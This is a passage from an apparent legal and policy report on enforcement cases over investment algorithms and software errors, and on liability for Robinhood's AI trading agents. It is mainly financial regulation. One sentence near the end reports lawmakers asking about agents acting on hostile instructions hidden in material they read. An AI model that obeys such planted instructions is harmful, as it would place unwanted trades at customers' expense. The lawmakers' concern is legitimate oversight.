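The public learns little from a negligence finding about which people inside the firm were at fault, since the SEC need not establish what any of them knew. But the Advisers Act also lets the SEC bring proceedings against anyone who caused a firm's violation through an act that the person knew or should have known would contribute to it. In BlueCrest's case, the SEC found that a small executive committee had made all the decisions about traders, the algorithm and disclosure. The SEC has not made public its reasons for charging only the firm, and a settlement often reflects what the respondent was willing to accept.

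### Would honest disclosure have been enough?

In all three orders, the SEC mainly punished firms for what they told clients or left out. Ally Invest's violation ended when it updated its disclosures in August 2025, and the SEC did not order it to hold less cash. Schwab also kept its product. It now urges clients in its disclosures to understand the role of cash and how the company earns income from it, according to *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*. Seward & Kissel concluded that BlueCrest could have run similar strategies for clients and insiders if it had disclosed them properly. A firm that accurately described a poor allocation might therefore have faced no case.

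Disclosure would not necessarily have protected Schwab, because it does not release an adviser from its duty of care. If Schwab had disclosed that its cash allocation would usually earn clients less at the same risk, the SEC could still have asked why it recommended that allocation to anyone. But that case would have been harder to win, because Schwab could have argued that it charged no advisory fee and that informed clients had chosen to pay through the cash allocation instead.

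British rules went further in BlueCrest's case. The FCA required firms to manage conflicts of interest fairly and treated disclosure as a fallback for when a firm's controls could not reliably prevent harm to clients. BlueCrest's main control was to let senior people who had a duty to both funds allocate the traders. The FCA found that this made the conflict worse, because those people had their own money in the insiders' fund. From July 2013 the prospectus stated that the investment manager had no obligation to treat investors fairly. The FCA said this could not remove the UK business's regulatory duties.

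Disclosure would probably have protected BlueCrest's clients better than Ally Invest's. BlueCrest's investors were institutions, some with consultants who could question the firm, and many withdrew when they learned about the insiders' fund. Ally Invest's intended clients included novices, and it recommended the account to them by default. A sentence about rebates in a long regulatory document might not have changed many of their decisions. A warning such as "This account may cost you $300 a year in lost returns" would have been more useful, although the firm would have had to explain its assumptions.

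Disclosure of an algorithm also has to be specific. If BlueCrest had told investors only that software managed part of the fund, they would not have known that the software earned less than the traders or that those traders now worked for insiders. The SEC criticised BlueCrest for not disclosing separately that a $28 million reduction in profits came from trades RMT had failed to copy. Debevoise's lawyers knew of no other case in which the SEC had expected such a disclosure from a fund that mixed human and algorithmic trading.

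### A private dispute over an AI-run account

Clients can also bring claims over how a firm described its AI. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to manage an account for MMWWVWM Limited (VWM), the investment company of the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan. VWM wanted trading with no human intervention, so that emotion and bias would play no part. Tyndaris said that a supercomputer called K1 would predict the mood of financial markets from news and social media, and would set stop losses, which are instructions to close a position once it has lost a certain amount.

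Trading began in December 2017. The account soon lost about $22 million, $20 million of it on 14 February 2018, and VWM demanded that Tyndaris stop trading. Tyndaris sued VWM in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The counterclaim was for $23 million, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*.

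Raffaele Costa, who ran Tyndaris, presented K1 to Li and persuaded him to invest. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* says Li went after the salesman because he could not sue the robot. However, the case was between the two companies, not the two men, and concerned what Tyndaris had promised. Tyndaris denied that Costa had exaggerated K1's abilities and said that nobody had guaranteed a profit.

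The loss alone would not have proved VWM's claim, because an accurately described system can lose money too. VWM needed to show that Tyndaris had made a false statement and that VWM had relied on it. Under English law, a company that persuades someone to sign a contract by making a false statement must usually pay for the resulting loss, unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. As under section 206(2), the client does not have to prove an intent to deceive.

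Some evidence suggested that K1 did not match its description. Daniel Mattes, whose Austrian company developed K1, said it was not designed to decide on stop losses. According to Financial Advisor, he said K1 only produced signals about market sentiment for Tyndaris to use. If he was right, somebody or something else had to make decisions that VWM believed K1 was making.

A trial could have tested that account. Simmons & Simmons, whose lawyers read the parties' court documents, lists other questions the judge would have faced, including whether Tyndaris had tested K1 properly and had enough expertise to run it. The judge would also have considered how much human intervention was appropriate and whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager. The last two questions were awkward for both sides because VWM had asked for a system without human intervention, but a prudent manager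 might still have stepped in to limit the losses.

The parties settled in May 2020, before the court could answer any of these questions, Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025) reports.

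## Errors in investment software and who was punished for them

An adviser can describe its software honestly and still lose clients' money because the software contains a mistake. Between 2011 and 2025, the SEC brought cases over investment software at AXA Rosenberg, Wealthfront, Betterment and Two Sigma. All four firms settled, so no court reviewed the findings. The SEC mostly punished false promises about the software or what people did after learning of a fault.

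### AXA Rosenberg: a hidden coding error

AXA Rosenberg, a California firm, managed money for institutions with a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. Its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, designed the model and wrote the original program, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). One part of the model estimated which companies were worth buying. Another part, the Risk Model, measured the risks specific to each company and the *common factor risks* that many companies share, such as those of an industry or country. The Optimizer weighed these results against each other and recommended a portfolio.

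In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model. Some parts of the model produced percentages and others produced decimals. When two programmers connected it to the Optimizer, they mistakenly left the decimals unconverted. An industry risk of 20%, expressed as 0.20, would therefore count as 0.2%, a hundredth of its true size.

Suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts of 50 oil companies, each with a company-specific risk of 15% and an industry risk of 20%. The company-specific risk shrinks to about 2% across the portfolio, because the companies' separate gains and losses partly cancel out. The industry risk stays at 20%, because a fall in the oil price lowers the value of all of them. An Optimizer that treated the 20% as 0.2% would calculate a total risk of about 2%, so industry risk would barely limit how many more oil shares it bought. AXA Rosenberg's clients did complain that they were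 overexposed to certain industries.

An employee found the error in late June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Rosenberg told him and the others who knew not to tell anyone else, even the global chief investment officer, and to wait until the next version of the Risk Model to correct it. He did not ask anyone to work out what the error had cost. In October he told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model. Meanwhile the firm's staff told clients that market volatility was to blame for their poor results and that the risk controls were working.

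The firm corrected its US portfolios in September 2009 and the rest by early November, but some members of the committee that approved the US change did not know the change fixed an error. The chief executive found out in November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. SEC examiners arrived on 31 March 2010, and the firm told them about the error at the end of that day. It did not tell clients until 15 April.

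The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost about $217 million. AXA Rosenberg's companies agreed to pay that amount to clients, plus a $25 million penalty, according to NYU's database of securities enforcement. The SEC also fined Rosenberg $2.5 million and barred him from the industry. It found that he violated section 206(1) of the Advisers Act, which requires more than negligence. In the case against Ally Invest, negligence was enough. Rosenberg owned or controlled 21% of the parent company, so if the companies paid the whole $242 million themselves, his share of the cost would have been about $51 million, or about 20 times his fine.

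The SEC did not charge the two programmers or the staff who gave clients false explanations, some of whom may not have known about the error. SEC (2012) credited a former senior executive for substantial cooperation with the investigation. The individual the SEC punished was the man who controlled the information, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Wealthfront: monitoring that did not exist

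Wealthfront's case involved no coding error. The robo-adviser offered *tax-loss harvesting*, which is selling an investment that has lost value so the client can deduct the loss, and usually buying a similar one to replace it. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $8,000. If she sells it and deducts the $2,000 loss from gains taxed at 20%, she saves $400 this year. Part of the benefit is only a delay, because she will owe more tax later if the replacement rises in value.

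A *wash sale* can cancel the immediate benefit. If she buys the same fund, or a substantially identical one, within 30 days of selling, she cannot use the loss on her US taxes yet. From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients in a white paper on its website that it monitored all their accounts "to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale". But it had never programmed the software to do this, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). Wash sales could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client asked for a trade.

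At least 31% of the accounts in the programme had some wash sales, but the cost was small for most of them. Wealthfront said that wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses it harvested between 2014 and 2016 and reduced the average client's yearly harvest from 5.8% to 5.67%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*. On a $50,000 account, that would be $65 less in losses to deduct, or about $16 in tax at a 25% rate. These figures are averages, and most accounts may have had no wash sales at all.

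Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which went to the US Treasury. The SEC did not order the firm to repay clients, but it did require the firm to send each of them a copy of the order. The penalty also covered other violations, including payments to bloggers who referred new clients, so it is unclear how much of it was for the false promise. The SEC charged no individuals and did not say who at Wealthfront knew that the statement was untrue. Whoever wrote the white paper may never have asked the engineers whether the statement was true.

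### The compliance rule and the 2017 guidance

The false promise was enough to violate section 206(2), which covers misleading statements made through negligence. The SEC also used Rule 206(4)-7, the *compliance rule*, against Wealthfront. The rule requires a registered adviser to have and follow written procedures "reasonably designed to prevent" breaches of the Advisers Act, review them every year, and appoint a chief compliance officer.

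A firm can break this rule by lacking a suitable procedure or by ignoring one it has. Wealthfront had no procedure for checking that its white paper matched its software. It did have a procedure for approving agreements with people it paid to find clients, but did not follow it for the bloggers. As with section 206(2), the SEC does not have to prove intent, and it need not show that the missing procedure harmed anyone.

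In February 2017, staff of the SEC's Division of Investment Management published guidance on how advisers' existing duties apply to robo-advisers. They suggested written procedures for testing an algorithm's code before use, monitoring its performance afterwards, telling clients about code changes that might materially affect their portfolios, and overseeing any outside company that develops or owns the code.

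The guidance also covered advice given without a human adviser. A robo-adviser's only information about a client may come from an online questionnaire, so the staff suggested that firms check whether the questions gather enough information and whether the system catches inconsistent answers. They also suggested that firms explain the algorithm's assumptions and limits, how much people oversee it, and when the firm might override it, for instance by halting trades in a crisis.

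This guidance is not binding, and it leaves each firm to decide how much testing is enough. The compliance rule requires only procedures that prevent violations of the law, and a programming mistake is not always a violation. A firm with sensible procedures can therefore release faulty code without breaking the rule.

### Betterment: old promises and new code

At Betterment, another robo-adviser, engineers changed the software and nobody told the people who described it. Its tax-loss harvesting scanned clients' accounts every trading day until January 2016, then every other day because of limits on how much client trading the company could handle. Betterment did not study how the change would affect clients or tell them about it, and some of its marketing mentioned daily scanning until 2019, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). About 25,000 clients lost $1.9 million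 in potential tax benefits, an average of about $76 each.

Betterment also restricted harvesting for clients who combined its own portfolio with one designed by another company. This was meant to avoid the bad tax result that could follow from a sale in one portfolio and a purchase in the other, but Betterment did not disclose the restriction until January 2019. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million, or roughly $310 each.

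Two coding errors affected fewer people than the change in scanning, but the average loss was about 20 times larger. Both errors switched off harvesting for clients who had chosen it. One stopped two databases from working together and affected at least 150 accounts for almost three years. The other affected more than 600 joint trust accounts. At least 700 accounts lost about $1.1 million in total, or about $1,570 each.

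Betterment learned of both errors only because someone outside the firm asked. In June 2018 a client's question led it to the fault in the trust accounts. It fixed the fault but told no other affected client, because it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything. In January 2019 an investment adviser who used Betterment's platform asked why its clients' accounts had so little harvesting, which was partly due to the database error. Betterment then wrote to affected clients that they might have missed some opportunities "in 2018", although it knew the problem went back to 2016. It credited some of them about $28,600 in total.

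The outside adviser's clients also received about $9,000 for the undisclosed restriction on combined portfolios. Betterment paid nothing at the time to its other clients with the same problem. Having a professional between them and the software helped the adviser's clients. The adviser had no access to the code but found the fault by comparing the results with what the software was supposed to do.

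Betterment adopted a policy on algorithms in July 2017, five months after the SEC staff's guidance. The policy required the chief compliance officer, or someone that officer chose, to decide whether software changes called for new disclosures. Betterment had made the change in scanning 18 months earlier. Until April 2021, the firm lacked adequate procedures for making sure its engineers and compliance staff talked to each other. It also could not tell the SEC which clients had switched on harvesting at certain times before October 2017, information it would need to work out whom to repay.

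The SEC found violations of section 206(2), the compliance rule and a record-keeping rule. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty into a fund for affected clients, more than twice their estimated $4 million in losses. The SEC charged no individuals. Betterment (2023) replied that the problems involved less than 1% of all the tax losses it had harvested since the service began. That is somewhat reassuring about the service as a whole, but not for a client whose harvesting had been off for two years.

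### Two Sigma: a weakness that an employee used

Employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, could alter trading models after the firm had approved them. The SEC found that staff had recognised weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025) reports that the SEC also penalised Two Sigma for making departing employees state that they had not complained to any government agency.

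The employee was Jian Wu, who built models that forecast the prices of shares and other investments. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), he secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He allegedly told the firm that the changed models' forecasts were unique.

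A copied forecast is harmful because a firm spreads its money across models assuming they disagree. Suppose it puts $100 million behind each of ten models, and the tenth secretly copies the first. The firm then has $200 million on one idea but believes it has $100 million on each of two. If that idea loses 5%, the firm loses $10 million instead of $5 million.

Wu's changes caused at least $165 million in harm to certain clients, which Two Sigma repaid. The firm also paid a $90 million penalty, which the SEC imposed in January 2025 for violations that included breaching the compliance rule and failing to supervise Wu. The SEC did not need to show that Two Sigma had lied to clients, because the firm had known about the weakness and had not fixed it. Staff had recognised it more than two and a half years before Wu allegedly began his changes, so a prompt repair could have prevented all of them.

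Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024, and he faces separate civil and criminal cases, both announced on 11 September 2025. The SEC wants him to give up his gains, pay a penalty and accept a ban from working with investment advisers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*. Each charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that Two Sigma paid him about $23 million at the end of one year because of the scheme, and that he made further changes to hide the scheme once the firm found out.

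Prosecutors called Wu a fugitive when they announced the charges, and he was still at large on 24 September 2025, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). Prosecutors also want to seize his Manhattan apartment. A federal criminal trial generally can't begin without the defendant, but the SEC could seek a default judgment in its civil case if Wu doesn't respond.

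The SEC treated Two Sigma as an offender in January 2025 and as a fraud victim in September. These positions are compatible because, even if Wu deceived his employer, Two Sigma still owed its clients a duty to control who could change the models.

### What the SEC punished

| | AXA Rosenberg | Wealthfront | Betterment | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Concealed a coding error | Promised monitoring it did not do | Misdescribed its service and left clients uninformed | Left a known weakness open |
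| Clients' losses | About $217 million | No total published | About $4 million in tax benefits | At least $165 million |
| Repayment | About $217 million | None ordered | From the $9 million penalty | $165 million |
| Penalty on the firm | $25 million | $250,000 | $9 million | $90 million |
| Individuals | Rosenberg fined and barred | None charged | None charged | Wu charged; case unresolved in September 2025 |

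AXA Rosenberg's error existed for 26 months before anyone noticed it, and the SEC's findings against Rosenberg himself concern only what he did after it was discovered. The firm was punished for hiding the error, but its repayment covered the whole loss, including the part from before anyone knew. Betterment comes closest to a case of punishment for the error itself, because two of its problems were coding faults, but even there the SEC criticised the firm for misinforming clients and repaying only some of them.

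This approach gives firms a reason to report errors, but perhaps a weak one. Suppose a firm cares only about money and would repay clients in full if it admitted an error. With AXA Rosenberg's figures, admitting the error costs $217 million, while hiding it and getting caught costs $242 million. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 90%. With Betterment's figures, $4 million and $9 million, the threshold falls to about 44%. These calculations leave out lawsuits and departing clients, which could cost a firm far more than the penalty. Still, they suggest why a personal ban matters, because a company can absorb a penalty more easily than an executive can start a new career.

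Punishing false promises can also lead firms to promise less. Betterment returned to daily scanning in April 2019 but did not restore the word "daily" to its disclosures. It thereby avoided making another false statement, but its clients could no longer hold it to a daily scan.

Cases like these may become rarer. Under Paul Atkins, the SEC has concentrated on traditional securities fraud, according to Cahill's *SEC Enforcement* (2026). The SEC did not accuse either robo-adviser here of intending to deceive anyone. But the agency has not abandoned such cases, since its March 2026 case against Ally Invest also rested on negligence.

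### Who pays for an honest mistake

Suppose a robo-adviser carefully tests an update and releases it. Three days later, the firm discovers that a rare fault has caused the software to sell the wrong fund in 2,000 accounts, at a cost of $150 each. It corrects the code that afternoon and tells every affected client. The firm has made no false statement and hidden nothing. If its procedures were reasonable, it has probably not broken the compliance rule either, even though they failed to prevent this error. The SEC could still argue that the coding was negligent and breached the firm's duty of care, but none of the four cases rests on that argument alone.

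The clients are still short $300,000 between them. They cannot sue for damages under section 206, so they would have to claim for negligence or breach of contract. The firm's careful testing is a good defence to negligence, and the contract may not help them either. In July 2018, for example, Betterment added a clause saying that it would not be liable for losses from failing to harvest "a particular loss at a particular time". The SEC objected that Betterment had not told existing clients about the change, but did not rule on whether the clause was valid. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $150 anyway, so the clients bear the loss unless the firm chooses to repay them.

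There is a good case for making the firm pay anyway. It wrote or bought the code, decided when to release it, and is the only party that could have tested it further. If it has 100,000 clients, it could recover the $300,000 by charging each of them $3. Otherwise, the affected clients would lose $150 each through bad luck. A firm that pays for every fault also has a reason to keep testing even after a regulator would consider its procedures reasonable.

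The main objection is that errors also produce gains. If the faulty update had cost 1,000 clients $150 each and earned another 1,000 the same amount, the firm would owe $150,000 for a mistake that left its clients no worse off overall. It could hardly ask the clients who gained to give the money back. A firm might accept that cost for a rare bug, but the same liability would make frequent updates expensive, including updates that fix other faults.

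A rule that firms must pay for errors would also need to define an error. AXA Rosenberg's was easy to recognise once found, because the designers meant the Optimizer to convert decimals and it did not. Betterment's was also easy to recognise, because clients had switched on a service that was off. A model that learns from data may have no written design to compare with its behaviour. If it gives too little weight to industry risk, the cause may be a flaw in its training or a reasonable forecast that turned out badly. Clients normally bear the cost of bad forecasts, so a firm would have a strong incentive to blame the loss on one.

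## Robinhood's AI agents and the customer who carries the responsibility

On 27 May 2026 the app-based brokerage Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect an AI agent to an account and leave it to place trades. No broker relays the agent's choices. The customer herself takes the role of the person who presents the AI's decisions, because she gives the agent its instructions, the orders go in under her name, and Robinhood's terms make her responsible for them.

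### What the agent can see and do

A customer gives an AI product, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, the address of a Robinhood server that uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. She then opens a separate Agentic account and puts money into it, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

The agent can trade only in that account, but it can read the balances, positions, account numbers and order history of every account she has at Robinhood. Once this information reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply to it instead of Robinhood's.

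At first, agents could place only ordinary share orders. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten commands, including one that simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another that places the order. Robinhood has since added options and crypto, according to Finder, a financial comparison site.

Robinhood's sample instructions vary widely in how much they leave the agent to decide. One is to buy $100 of a certain stock whenever the price falls 2% or more in a day. The customer has already made that investment decision, and the agent only watches the price. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves almost every decision to the agent.

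The customer can ask to see each order before the agent places it, or let the agent trade without asking. Finder reports that Robinhood was still rolling out its own approval setting for outside agents, so some customers presumably had to trust the agent to ask first. Robinhood notifies the customer whenever the agent trades, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time.

On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version inside its own app for people who don't want to connect anything. The customer names the agent and chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Approvals are on unless she turns them off. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would let the agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

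By then more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts. Their agents used Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or nearly 200 times per customer, though most of these uses were probably price checks rather than orders. Finder, citing Robinhood, gives a later count of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades. On the October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said the accounts held over $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That would average about $1,250 for each of the 200,000 customers.

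Robinhood tells these customers that "all investment decisions are yours". In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) added that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The customer bears the loss from an agent's bad trade, even when the agent can trade without the customer's approval (PYMNTS, *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, 2026).

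In the same announcement, Robinhood promised that if a trade looked wrong, its support staff could review what the customer had asked for and what the agent had done. Checking afterwards is different from monitoring, so this is consistent with the earlier statement. But it means Robinhood may be better able to explain a bad trade than the customer, who accepted the responsibility that Robinhood disclaimed.

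### What counts as a recommendation

Suppose a nurse puts $5,000 into an agentic account, asks for a portfolio of AI suppliers and turns off approvals. Over two months the agent trades 90 times and loses $1,400. Robinhood must always seek good prices for her orders, keep records and protect her data, but it doesn't have to consider whether the trades made sense for her unless it made a recommendation.

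In Notice to Members 01-23 (2001), FINRA's predecessor explained how to identify an online recommendation. The test is mainly whether a customer would reasonably see the message as a "call to action", given its content, context and presentation. It is objective, so it does not depend on what the broker thought it was doing. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. A message that meets the test is a recommendation even if it carries a disclaimer.

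Under the notice, for example, a broker can offer a tool that searches a wide range of shares by objective criteria without making a recommendation, as long as it doesn't tilt the results towards certain shares. The broker does make a recommendation if a customer enters her goal, age, finances and risk tolerance and the tool returns a list of specific securities to buy or sell, or if software tracks what she does online and sends her suggestions based on it.

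The SEC kept this approach when it adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019. It declined to write a precise definition and said that each case depends on its facts and circumstances. A broker therefore can't escape the rule by renaming its advice, but it can't be certain whether the rule applies until a regulator or arbitrator looks at the case.

If no one recommended the $1.6 billion in trades, no one has to check whether there were too many of them. If half of that total was purchases, customers bought $800 million of investments in five or six months, using accounts that held about $250 million. That is a yearly turnover of about seven, above the usual warning level of six for trades that a broker recommends. The comparison is rough because the total may count options at the value of the underlying shares.

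### The earlier fight over prompts

Robinhood has been in a dispute before over whether it advises its customers. In December 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator accused it of breaching a new state rule that makes brokers fiduciaries when they give advice. The complaint concerned features such as confetti on the screen after a trade, notifications, and lists of popular stocks. The regulator alleged that one customer with no investment experience had made more than 12,700 trades in just over six months. Robinhood argued that its customers direct their own trading and that it does not make recommendations.

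Robinhood sued to overturn the rule and won in a lower court in 2022. The state's highest court reversed that decision in August 2023, holding that Massachusetts could demand more of brokers than Regulation Best Interest does. In January 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million and to change how its app engages customers, in a settlement that also covered a data breach. The courts had decided only whether the state could have its rule, not whether a list of popular stocks is a recommendation.

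An AI agent's suggestion is more like a recommendation than that list was, because an agent can read one customer's holdings and name a single share for her to buy, while every customer saw much the same list. Robinhood's notifications were closer to recommendations in one respect, since Robinhood sent them without being asked, while a customer has to ask the agent. That difference seems minor, because a broker who tells a client what to buy is making a recommendation even if she asked for it.

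### An outside agent that the customer chose

If the nurse uses an agent she already pays for, Robinhood has very probably made no recommendation to her. It supplies the prices, the account data and a way to place orders, but has no part in choosing the shares. Brokers have long accepted orders from customers' own trading programs without being treated as recommending the trades. Robinhood also lists many compatible AI products without ranking them.

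The AI developer is then the only company that might have advised the nurse. The Advisers Act would cover the developer only if it is in the business of giving such advice and no exclusion applies. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register, because the newsletter gave the same impersonal advice to every reader. An agent that chooses shares after reading the nurse's account gives much more personal advice.

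The developer could reply that it sells a general-purpose assistant and is not in the investment advice business. Most of its customers use the product for other things, and it may not know that the nurse has connected it to a brokerage account. This argument is serious, and courts do not seem to have tested it. If it succeeds, no company owes the nurse an adviser's duty for the personal investment advice she took from the system.

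### An agent that the broker promotes

The broker's position changes if it steers her towards the agent. Suppose Robinhood messaged the nurse that she had $5,000 in cash and suggested that a particular outside agent could invest it. The message names no shares, but Regulation Best Interest also covers recommendations of investment strategies and types of account. Having used her own balance to suggest that agent, Robinhood would need a reasonable basis for believing that the suggestion was in her best interest, which would be difficult if it had never examined the agent.

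At the September launch, a Robinhood executive said "you're at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood". It would be hard to call this general advertisement a recommendation under the rule, because he was addressing everyone and did not mention an investment.

Robinhood's new Agent Apps are harder to classify. They are subscriptions to data and tools from 11 outside companies, and those with published prices cost $5 to $30 a month. The announcement describes one as a way to "find your next options trade". FINRA treats outside content as a firm's own if the firm helped prepare or endorsed it. Admitting a company to an app store probably does not count as endorsing everything its tool produces, but showing the tool to a particular customer under the heading "Recommended for you" would come much closer to an endorsement.

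### The broker's own agent

Robinhood Agents come closest to a broker's recommendation. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the agent before release, calls it "a first-party experience" that runs on another company's model. Robinhood provides the tools, skills and interface. The agent remembers the user's holdings and past conversations and uses them to personalise its answers.

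The same agreement states that the agent does not give advice or recommendations and that its output comes from the outside model, not from Robinhood. Customers' terms may differ. But the disclaimer on *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's public page advertising the in-app agents, still refers to third-party agents that Robinhood does not control or recommend.

The denial is unlikely to settle much, because an agent that receives the nurse's holdings and goal and then names three shares is very similar to the portfolio tool in the 2001 notice. Using an outside model is not a convincing excuse either, because the salesman in *Hanly* also relied on a report someone else wrote. Robinhood chose the models, connected them to its customers' accounts and put its own name on the result.

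Robinhood may face more legal risk when the nurse turns approvals off, even though the agent then trades without suggesting anything to her. In *Rafael Pinchas* (1999), the SEC treated trades that a broker made without the client's specific authorisation as implicitly recommended. It also wrote in 2019 that a broker with unlimited discretion over a client's account is acting as an investment adviser. If the agent's discretion counts as Robinhood's, Robinhood could owe her a fiduciary duty while the agent runs.

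Robinhood would answer that she set the strategy and the agent carried it out. That fits an order to buy $100 of one stock after every 2% fall, but it fits poorly when the instruction is to find promising AI suppliers. She authorised buying shares in companies she had never heard of only in the sense that she authorised the agent to choose.

Robinhood labels some automated suggestions as recommendations. It offers First Trade Recommendations to customers who have not yet directed a trade and describes the product in a disclosure under Regulation Best Interest. But in the terms for its AI assistant, Cortex, it states that a response is "not a recommendation to buy, sell, or hold" any security. A new investor could easily take both as advice. PYMNTS found that 37% of the heaviest AI users rely on AI as their main tool for managing money.

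No regulator or court seems to have ruled on an in-app trading agent, so Robinhood may still persuade one that the customer is in charge. That argument would be most plausible if the agent gave her several options, with reasons for and against each, and let her choose.

### What a contract can shift

The nurse agreed to assume all risk for her agent's trades. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it, or the rules of a body such as FINRA. Section 215(a) of the Advisers Act does the same for advisers' obligations. These provisions protect only existing duties. If Robinhood made no recommendation to her, it had no duty of care over her choice of investments, so her agreement did not waive one.

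The same sentence can therefore be effective in one version of the service and worthless in another:

| Term | If the broker made no recommendation | If the broker made a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Investment decisions are the customer's | Accurately describes who owes what | Does not remove the duty of care |
| The broker is not responsible for losses caused by the agent | Probably valid, subject to state contract law | Void if it waives the broker's duties under the rules |
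| The broker does not supervise the agent | Describes the service | May help prove that the broker failed to supervise |
| Disputes go to arbitration | Generally valid | Generally valid |

The third term could hurt Robinhood. A firm that must supervise its recommendations gains nothing by saying that it doesn't, and an examiner could use that statement against it.

An agreement to arbitrate is enforceable because it changes where the customer brings her claim but leaves the broker's obligations to her intact. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court held that section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids waivers of the Act's substantive obligations, and that an agreement to arbitrate is not such a waiver. FINRA's rules do forbid arbitration agreements that limit what the arbitrators can award.

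A contract also does little to determine who is punished. In the employee agreement, the user accepts full responsibility if the agent's orders amount to market manipulation, whether or not she intended it. That may settle whether she or Robinhood pays, but it cannot take the place of the intent that the main federal ban on manipulation requires, and it does not stop a regulator from asking why the broker let the orders through.

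A void term can still harm customers who believe it. If the nurse reads that she bears all the risk, she may never ask whether she has a claim. This is why the SEC acts against misleading *hedge clauses*, terms that appear to limit an adviser's liability more than the law allows. In January 2022 it fined Comprehensive Capital Management, an adviser with mostly retail clients, $50,000 over such a clause.

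The latest case came on 30 October 2026, when the SEC settled with Snowden Capital Advisors, an adviser with about $8.9 billion under management. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026), the SEC found that terms in Snowden's retail contracts could lead clients to believe they had given up rights that nobody can waive. Snowden had adopted a policy against these clauses but never removed them. It agreed to pay $364,590, including a $100,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The case also involved undisclosed conflicts of interest, so the clauses account for only part of that sum.

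Both cases rested on section 206 of the Advisers Act, so they would apply directly to Robinhood only if its agent made the company an adviser. In that case, a blunt sentence such as "You assume all risk" would be unwise in a notice to retail clients. The employee agreement at least limits liability only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", a phrase missing from the public disclaimers, but few customers would probably know what the law permits.

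If a court found instead that the AI developer was an unregistered adviser, the nurse would get back far less than the $1,400 she lost. The 1979 decision in *Transamerica* denied clients damages under section 206 but allowed them to ask a court to undo an unlawful advisory contract and return what they paid for it. If her subscription cost $20 a month, two months' fees would be $40.

### Whether the rules need to change

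In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have applied whether or not a firm made a recommendation. Brokers and advisers would have had to check the technology they use in dealing with investors for conflicts that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. They would have had to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than simply disclose it. The rule would have covered a prompt that encouraged customers to trade more because trading earned the firm money.

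Industry groups strongly opposed the proposal. Its definition of technology covered almost any method of predicting or guiding investors' behaviour, which critics said would include spreadsheets and retirement calculators. They also argued that Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty already dealt with conflicts, and that firms would drop useful tools to avoid the cost of testing them. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with more than a dozen other proposals.

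The critics were right about the definition, which would have made firms study a lot of harmless software. Their claim that existing duties were enough is weaker, because brokers' main duties apply only once they make a recommendation, and the proposal was partly about prompts that don't count as recommendations.

On 23 June 2026 seven House Democrats wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents at retail brokerages and urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal. They asked 13 questions (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). The two central ones are whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest, and when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

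The members also ask whether the SEC approved the launch of agentic trading or gave any brokerage formal relief, and whether it requires safeguards such as limits on order size. They ask what would happen if an agent acted on false information or on hostile instructions hidden in something it read, and they worry that agents trained on similar data might all sell at once. Their last question is whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

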